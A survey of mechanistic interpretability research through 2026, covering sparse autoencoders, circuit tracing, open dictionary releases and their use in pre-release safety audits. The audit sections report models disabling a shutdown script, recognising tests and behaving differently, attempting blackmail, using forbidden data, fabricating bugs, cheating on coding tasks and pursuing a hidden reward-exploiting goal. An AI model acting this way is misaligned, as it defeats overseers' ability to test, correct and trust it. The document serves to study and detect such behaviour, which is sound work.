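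In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that companies should invest less in mechanistic interpretability. They compared AI models to weather systems and brains, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because nobody can follow every molecule or neuron. They doubted that anyone could condense a model's terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, and argued that any such summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

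They also cited earlier disappointing results. In one study, saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handle multiple-choice questions, but those parts worked less well when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh, given that researchers could predict some of the effects of changing latents in Haiku. Their point about unusual cases is stronger, and the harmful-intent test fits it, since the SAE's reconstruction lost little on familiar prompts and much more on unfamiliar ones.

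Their alternative was representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he had a stake in the argument, as Amodei did. Wu and colleagues had included one of its standard methods in *AxBench*, and found that steering through internal representations generally lagged behind prompting and fine-tuning. Their results therefore support trying those two methods first, and don't clearly favour either side of the argument.

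Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities also acknowledged many gaps in the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Jeff Wu, had managed the core researchers on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and by then worked at Anthropic. The group wrote that existing methods need conceptual and practical improvements, and that researchers must still work out how to apply them to specific goals. They also listed social and political questions about how people will use the research. Smith and colleagues referred readers to this review for further problems with SAEs.

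### Google DeepMind's pragmatic program

By July 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, as he told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview. Around December 1 the team announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented the new strategy in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team wrote that its own and other groups' ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, and that it would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It still considered reverse-engineering one bet among several, but said the new approach did not count as mechanistic interpretability.

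Under the new approach, researchers choose a safety goal and then a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to stop if they find nothing promising within two weeks.

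The team judged its own SAE research by this standard. It had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what a lower error would make possible, and it believed it had learned far more from practical tests like the one on harmful intent. This criticism applies more to the design of new SAEs than to *Gemma Scope*, because outside groups such as Wu and colleagues relied on those open dictionaries for their comparisons.

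The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the new method. In one experiment, the model was working through maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, rather than trying to preserve itself. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team also pointed out that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

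Critics of the program worried that it would discourage basic research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that interpretability work has to beat methods that don't carry its overhead, so the work that survives need not produce any understanding.

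The DeepMind team's post partly supports the critics. The team considered Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic unusually successful, although that group usually explores a model freely and uses measurable tasks only to check its findings at the end. The team attributed this success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers lack. In 2026 Google DeepMind's published work on Gemini's internals still relied on simple probes.

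### OpenAI trains models with few connections

On November 13, 2025, two weeks before the DeepMind announcement, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). It describes language models trained with most of their weights at zero to make them easier to understand. This method tries to keep concepts separate during training, whereas an SAE tries to separate them in a finished model. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

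They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing every other part of the model with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely harmed the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

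The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, led to a more demanding test. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. The average is 0.2 when two open brackets appear among 10 tokens and 0.1 when one does, but only 0.05 when two appear among 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. The full model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which had been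 trained differently. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than a small circuit is on its own.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They wrote that this method could not be used to fully interpret a frontier model, and that training an interpretable frontier model this way would be infeasible. They hoped to reach the ability of GPT-3.

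They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model's activations, the existing model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

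OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI pursued it partly because written reasoning may stop being informative. The DeepMind team saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough to use on frontier models.

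*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines single weights in OpenAI's sparse code model and in two small models trained on simple stories. A substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, including Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters. This supports OpenAI's claim about interpretability, but the models are all tiny by commercial standards, so the problem of compute remains unsolved.

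## May 2025 onward: open circuit-tracing tools and Gemma Scope 2

When Anthropic published its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, readers could browse the graphs but had no public code for calculating new ones. On May 29 Anthropic released an open-source library for this, circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows program, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, lead authors on the two Haiku papers. Decode Research, which supports the website Neuronpedia, connected the library to the site so that people could trace circuits without writing code.

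Anthropic did not release Claude's weights or dictionaries, so outsiders can use the library only on models whose weights are public. The first were two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used the transcoders from Google DeepMind's 2024 *Gemma Scope*.

### What a user does

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, divide the study of circuits into four steps: training transcoders, finding a circuit, displaying it, and testing it. Their library covers the last three, because training takes a lot of compute and other libraries already did it. A session goes as follows:

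1. The user names a model and a set of transcoders, and the library loads both.
2. The user enters a prompt. The library calculates a graph that leads to the ten likeliest next tokens, or to fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability.
3. The user chooses how much influence to keep. The library prunes the rest and opens the graph in a browser.
4. The user reads the texts that activate each latent, labels the latents and groups them into supernodes.
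5. The user sets some latents to new values and checks whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it explains. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so it uses about as much GPU memory as the model alone. Earlier open-source work had traced circuits in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the new library could handle 14 billion. Tracing circuits in Gemma 2 2B takes about 15 GB of GPU memory, which is available for free on Google's Colab notebook service.

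The number of active latents grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the table of connections between them soon becomes too large, so users can cap the number of latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library, kept the 7,500 most influential.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library by repeating two of the Haiku experiments on Gemma 2 2B. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found latents for Texas, as in Haiku. They set these to −4 times their normal value and raised latents for California to ten times their normal value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. In the second experiment, they suppressed latents for Spanish, and Gemma finished a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

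The Dallas result shows that the intermediate step also occurs outside Haiku. The effect was weaker than in Haiku, where setting California latents to only twice their normal value had brought "Sacramento" to 97%. The researchers chose cases that had already worked, so the tests show that the library functions but not how often a new graph will be right.

### Neuronpedia's part

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that its users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, about two weeks after the release. They could enter any prompt for Gemma 2 2B and get a graph in seconds, but for Haiku the site could show only the ready-made graphs from Anthropic's paper.

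The site also labels latents automatically, which saves users some of the slowest work. Lin's team changed the labelling method because it relied mainly on the tokens that activate a latent and made little use of the latent's effect on what the model writes next. The old method described one latent as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method, which also uses the tokens that a latent promotes, labelled it "cities". Lin supports the change with examples rather than scores, and warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts.

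By August the site could also steer latents within a graph. When Lin suppressed the Texas step in Gemma's Dallas graph, the answer became Albany, which was also Haiku's most likely answer in the same test. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) calls this strong evidence but not proof. The same post describes a joint study by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, in which four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder. It also announces open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and an EleutherAI library for training more of them with few GPUs.

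The site limited prompts to 64 tokens, and its graphs, like Anthropic's originals, did not explain attention. A Fudan University team called OpenMOSS later addressed this problem in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The team's graphs include latents for attention, and Neuronpedia shows which pairs of latents cause an attention latent to attend from one position to another.

### What Google DeepMind released in December 2025

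On December 19, 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To build it, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the 2024 release, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. To their knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

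| Tool | Gemma 3 models | Layers | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention output, MLP output and residual stream | All five | Every layer | 256k latents |
| Wider SAEs on the residual stream | All five | Four layers, separately | 1 million |
| Single-layer transcoders | All five | Every layer | 256k |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers, jointly | 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B only | Every layer, jointly | 512k |

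The team also began training the dictionaries toward a target number of active latents per token, such as 10, 50 or 150, by penalizing the distance from that target. Previously, it had chosen a sparsity penalty and then seen how many latents stayed active. The new training also penalized latents that were active too often, which eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these had remained in the 2024 design.

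Every tool also comes in a version for the chat model. The team fine-tuned the original dictionaries on Gemma's responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. In 2024 it had done this for only a few SAEs.

Many of the transcoders have a skip connection, which adds a direct path from the MLP layer's input x to its predicted output:

ŷ = Df + b + Wx

The skip connection's matrix, W, learns the linear part of the layer's computation, such as rotating a signal, leaving the latents to model the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. However, Wx does not consist of latents, so researchers cannot label what passes through it.

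Circuit-tracer also had a bug in how it handled skip connections. It left out the skip term, Wx, when calculating how much of a layer's output the transcoder had failed to predict. Release notes from Decode Research, which has since taken over the library, report that this inflated the error nodes in graphs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 1B. The graphs therefore made those transcoders look worse than they were. A January 2026 release fixed the bug.

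### Training across layers

Ameisen and colleagues had suggested reducing the computation for CLTs by skipping inactive latents. McDougall and colleagues did this with a variant of OpenAI's GPU routines, and their computation then grew roughly in proportion to the model's depth instead of its square. The encoders still score every latent, but each layer has only one encoder. Decoding is the quadratic part, and the routines decode only the active latents, about 50 or 150 per token in the released CLTs.

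Skipping arithmetic does not reduce the memory the weights need. The team split the decoder weights across many chips and kept as few duplicate copies as possible to limit communication between chips.

The team also shortened training by starting each multi-layer dictionary from SAEs or transcoders it had already trained on single layers. Simply joining these produced many duplicate latents, since SAEs at different layers often learn the same concept. To avoid these, the team went through the layers in order, and each time it selected a latent, it excluded the latents in later layers that would respond most strongly to that latent's output. It selected latents from the top of each dictionary's list because it had used Matryoshka training, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the first latents also work as a small dictionary by themselves.

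The joined dictionary starts with more active latents than the team wanted, so training gradually lowered the target number over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training. McDougall and colleagues conclude that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. But training may have stayed near its starting point and missed a better solution.

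### Where full coverage stopped

Even with these savings, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. The technical paper gives no separate reason for stopping there, but the number of decoder matrices may explain it. A CLT needs 171 for the 18 layers of the 270M model and 351 for the 26 layers of the 1B model, and would need 1,953 for the 62 layers of the 27B model. Each matrix is also larger in a larger model because the activation vectors are longer.

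For the other three sizes, the nearest substitute is a crosscoder on four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from one of these layers and helps reconstruct the activations there and at the later ones, which takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 decoders regardless of the model's depth. A crosscoder can show that a concept persists from the first of these layers to the third, but it can't replace the MLP layers, so it can't produce a complete attribution graph. Graphs of the larger Gemma 3 models require single-layer transcoders.

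The limit depends on how much a group will spend and how large a dictionary it wants. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, which is for a modified copy of the library, lists a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, but only single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3.

McDougall and colleagues also compared the graphs that the two kinds of transcoder produce, using the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and an acronym prompt similar to one of Anthropic's, "The National Data Authority (N". They counted how many of the most influential latents in each graph it took to reach a given share of the total influence. The CLT needed fewer than the single-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both. This agrees with Anthropic's results and shows that CLT graphs are more concise, but not that they are more accurate, since a CLT can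 merge separate steps.

The team made this release while it was losing interest in designing better SAEs, and it repeated that the field has no reliable way to measure their quality. The release was consistent with these views because the training code already existed and the dictionaries let outsiders investigate the team's doubts. In its list of open problems, the team asks people to find tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines, and to check whether SAEs combine unrelated concepts into one latent only to improve sparsity. But without an agreed measure, neither the team nor its users can say how much better the 2025 dictionaries are than those of 2024.

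### Releases for Llama and Qwen

Other groups have extended the approach to more model families. In 2024, OpenMOSS released *Llama Scope*, with SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire published an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, which is about two and a half times the size of the largest Gemma 3. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed five releases by one researcher, David Chanin, including SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so someone outside a large laboratory can now train useful dictionaries for recent models. The site offered a search over 50 million latents and other directions. Anthropic helps fund it.

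The largest of the newer releases for which details are public is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, two of which are mixtures of experts. It has two SAEs per layer, 544 in total, all trained on the residual stream with 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. The team used OpenAI's TopK design and OpenAI's remedy for dead latents, and almost all the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents.

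The Qwen Team also used the dictionaries in model development. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, and the answer then stayed in English. The team later added a penalty on such latents to fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, it steered latents related to repetition to make the model produce endless loops, which are otherwise rare, and used them as examples of what to avoid.

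The team also used latents to judge benchmarks, by recording which latents each question activates. If a small sample of questions activates nearly all the latents that the full set does, the benchmark is probably redundant. This takes much less computation than running many models on every question, but it assumes that latents correspond to skills.

A second Alibaba group trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models at three sites, but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. The group used 14 Nvidia GPUs, and its training data was educational web text instead of conversations. In June 2026 it promised to release the weights and code within months.

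Their measurements differ from Google DeepMind's on one point. In Gemma, reconstructions of the residual stream harmed predictions more than reconstructions of single attention or MLP layers, while in Qwen3-1.7B the attention reconstructions did the most harm. The difference may come from the models, the training text or the way each group measured the harm, so a pattern found in one release may not hold in another.

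Published reconstruction errors are even harder to compare, because a few activations contain very large values, often at the first token of a text. If an SAE rebuilds the activation (100, 1, 1, 1) as (100, 0, 0, 0), its squared error is 3, compared with 10,003 for predicting all zeros. By this measure the SAE leaves only 0.03% unexplained, even though it has lost three of the four values.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports two errors for each of 44 released SAEs, one for the whole activation and one for its content without the massive part. The SAEs include some from both Gemma Scope releases, *Llama Scope* and OpenAI's set for GPT-2. The Google DeepMind and OpenMOSS SAEs leave out special tokens, such as the one that starts a text. The Qwen Team dropped activations above a certain size during training but did not publish the cutoff, so outsiders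 can't exactly reproduce its training conditions when they compare its SAEs with the others.

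## 2025 and 2026: interpretability in audits of released models

Open tools help outsiders study models that are already public. Anthropic has also used interpretability on its own models shortly before release, when it can still respond to a finding by delaying the model, repeating a test or warning users.

### A game with a planted goal

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams of auditors could discover a model's hidden goal of exploiting reward-model biases. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same goal in a variant of Haiku. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), some teams could only send the model text and read its replies (black-box access), while others could also examine its internals (white-box access).

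By Amodei's account, only some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, which suggests that the tools were useful but not essential. The game was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew the model had a flaw, whereas auditors of a new commercial model don't know whether there is anything to find. If they find nothing, they have no known answer to check for what they missed.

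### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

Later in 2025 Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and described the work in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model. The white-box section takes up 26 pages, more than any other, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*.

The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody will notice. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognized the tests, it might behave worse in real use.

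The researchers first looked for changes inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same prompts and ranked an SAE's latents by how much their average activation had risen. The latents' index numbers exceed one million, so the SAE had at least that many. On the honeypots, the latent that rose most responds to fake or suspicious content. On a set of blackmail scenarios, the top two respond to machine-generated text and to discussions of AI safety.

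The ranking needed much human judgment. On tests about financial crime, the latent that rose most responds to sexual role-play. An automated system wrote most of the labels, but people had rewritten the labels of all four latents the team chose to study further.

Another technique, which Goodfire had proposed, needs no dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between two models by changing the scores that they give to each possible next token:

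amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 2.0 and the old one gives it 0.5, an α of 1 produces an amplified score of 3.5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made remarks about tests more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one example, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test but the amplified version did. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a situation as a test even when its answer doesn't mention one.

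To test whether such representations affect behaviour, the team steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were the directions of SAE latents. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with one direction suppressed |
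|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime prompts | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made remarks about tests much rarer. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones had a smaller effect on the remarks and caused no misconduct, so it is less likely that any strong disturbance would have produced the same result.

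Without any suppression, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts, so Sonnet 4.5 did better even under suppression. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and in some cases misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4.

The team also suppressed directions during longer simulated scenarios run by another AI model. When the team suppressed the latent for fake content, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

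The experiments have several weaknesses. The team adjusted the steering strength by hand to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text. The random latents used as a control matched the chosen latents in strength, but the contrastive vectors varied in size, so the control fits those vectors less well. The highest rate, 8–9%, comes from the best of 14 directions and amounts to eight or nine answers. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic notes is unusual in natural misconduct.

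Steering also does not measure how much these latents affect the model's behavior without intervention, so the researchers collected 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, ten to each honeypot. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Recognizing tests therefore seems to cause little of the ordinary variation in the model's behavior.

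Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was "very likely" among the most trustworthy systems yet released. It found the white-box results partly reassuring, because most of the model's good behaviour persisted under the suppression, but also took them as a reason to build more realistic tests. It recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety checks.

### The cards that followed

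Evaluation awareness soon affected what Anthropic published. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 card that Willison reproduced, the company declined to report full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that these scenarios were tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to be representative. The company based this decision on what the model wrote. It assumed that Haiku 4.5 also recognized tests without saying so, but cited no measurement of the model's internals in that passage.

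Anthropic continued to use dictionaries in 2026. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the auditors trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents influenced its actions. The latents included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing.

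The results for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later that month, were less reassuring than those for Sonnet 4.5. All Things How, a technology website, reports that suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the result needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it. It had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the assessment. According to the review, Anthropic had worked under time pressure and some questions about evaluation awareness were still open.

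In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, which makes them harder to explain as misunderstandings. Anthropic still describes the alignment risk as "very low". The summary originally said "low", but Anthropic changed it on June 25 to agree with a later section (Anthropic, 2026).

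Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company says the effects on behaviour have been modest so far, but that the trend deserves close observation.

An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also notes that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

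### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, a readout that doesn't produce lists of latents. The company wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught it a lot but "don't speak for themselves". Someone still has to work out what a set of active latents means.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that encodes activations as written descriptions. One language model turns an activation into text, another reconstructs the activation from that text, and reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In the paper's quantitative tests, the descriptions became more informative during training. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction,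 so a description can read well and still contain false claims about the model.

The author list reflects staff moves within the field. It includes Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who had both worked on interpretability at OpenAI, but the paper's only listed affiliation is Anthropic. Subhash Kantamneni, one of its lead authors, had earlier tested SAE probes against simple baselines.

Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. According to a blog summary by monkfrom.earth, this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. These figures suggest that evaluation awareness extends to ordinary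 tests of ability, which don't tempt the model to misbehave.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that requires no training. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, next or later in the text.

To build it, the researchers take an activation h at one layer and calculate how a small change in it would alter the final layer's activation at the same token and at every later one. The result is a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. They average these tables over all positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This produces one matrix J for each layer, and the readout is

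scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix with which the model converts its final activation into a score for each token. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one context.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose an activation is (1, 2), and the final layer uses the first number for "fake" and the second for "recipe". The logit lens would rank "recipe" first. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, J contains that swap, and the J-lens correctly ranks "fake" first. In practice, the two lenses agree in late layers, but only the J-lens gives readable results in somewhat earlier ones.

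Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then took the model's full representation of various concepts and split each into the part that a few lens directions can express and the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it alone brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

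These results led Gurnee and colleagues to compare the lens directions to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once, and people can report it and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the result does not settle questions about subjective experience.

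Typically about 25 lens directions are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in an activation. Much of the rest seems to be routine processing such as grammar, but a harmful habit that the model has practised enough might also run there, so auditors using the lens could miss it. The lens also has only one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black".

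### What the lens found in audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the blackmail scenario, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about thirty words related to testing and ran the scenario 180 times. Remarks about a test fell from 71% to 3% of answers, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13. The researchers had chosen the words from readouts on the same six prompts, so the figures may not carry over to other scenarios. In most runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

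In one of the cases from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model could not find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fabricated one. The word "panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model's own text mentioned deception.

The lens also worked on the model from the auditing game. At the start of the model's answers, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words on all kinds of prompts, including a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens found neither in the model with the hidden goal. The result is impressive for such a simple method, but the researchers already knew which two words to count.

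In a similar test, the researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers, the readout included words such as "fraud" and "secretly", though nothing in the prompts suggested deception. However, the same words had appeared at an earlier stage, after the model was trained on documents about cheating and before it was rewarded for cheating. The readout may therefore not distinguish a model that has learned about cheating from one that will cheat.

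In the closest thing to a direct comparison of the methods, an AI investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did modestly better overall than an SAE. It did about as well as the natural language autoencoder on four transcripts but much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. The correct answers came from the study that introduced the natural language autoencoder, which favours that method, and six transcripts are too few for a firm ranking.

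The lens is still weak as an automatic alarm. The natural language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as cases of unspoken evaluation awareness. A score based on two lens words ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. A threshold that caught three quarters of the flagged positions and wrongly caught a fifth of the others would raise about 18,900 alarms, of which about 150 would be correct.

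### What each method costs

Anthropic has not published the compute used for any of these audits, but the published methods allow a rough comparison of the J-lens with a cross-layer transcoder on a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. The model's activations have 3,584 numbers, and the J-lens needs one backward pass for each number on every prompt, which makes about 3.6 million passes over 128 tokens. If a backward pass takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass, the total is about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/800 of what Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on the same model.

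| Method | Data needed | Size of the result | Compute for a 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | Two prompts | One vector | Negligible |
| J-lens, all layers | 1,000 prompts | 540 million numbers | About 5 GPU hours |
| SAE with 131,072 latents, one site | 8 billion activations (104 TiB) | 0.94 billion weights | A day on eight TPU chips |
| Cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents | 3 billion tokens | About 400 billion weights | About 3,844 GPU hours |

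The J-lens figures are calculated from the recipe. The J-lens outperformed the logit lens even with only ten prompts. Natural language autoencoders are harder to compare because they require training two language models. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as simple and needing little compute compared with both natural language autoencoders and SAEs.

The lens can also produce a kind of attribution graph without a dictionary. The nodes are lens directions, so each has a word as its label. In a graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order, and swapping 42 for 63 made the model answer 70. But most of the influence in these graphs passes through unlabelled remainders, so they explain much less than graphs based on transcoders.

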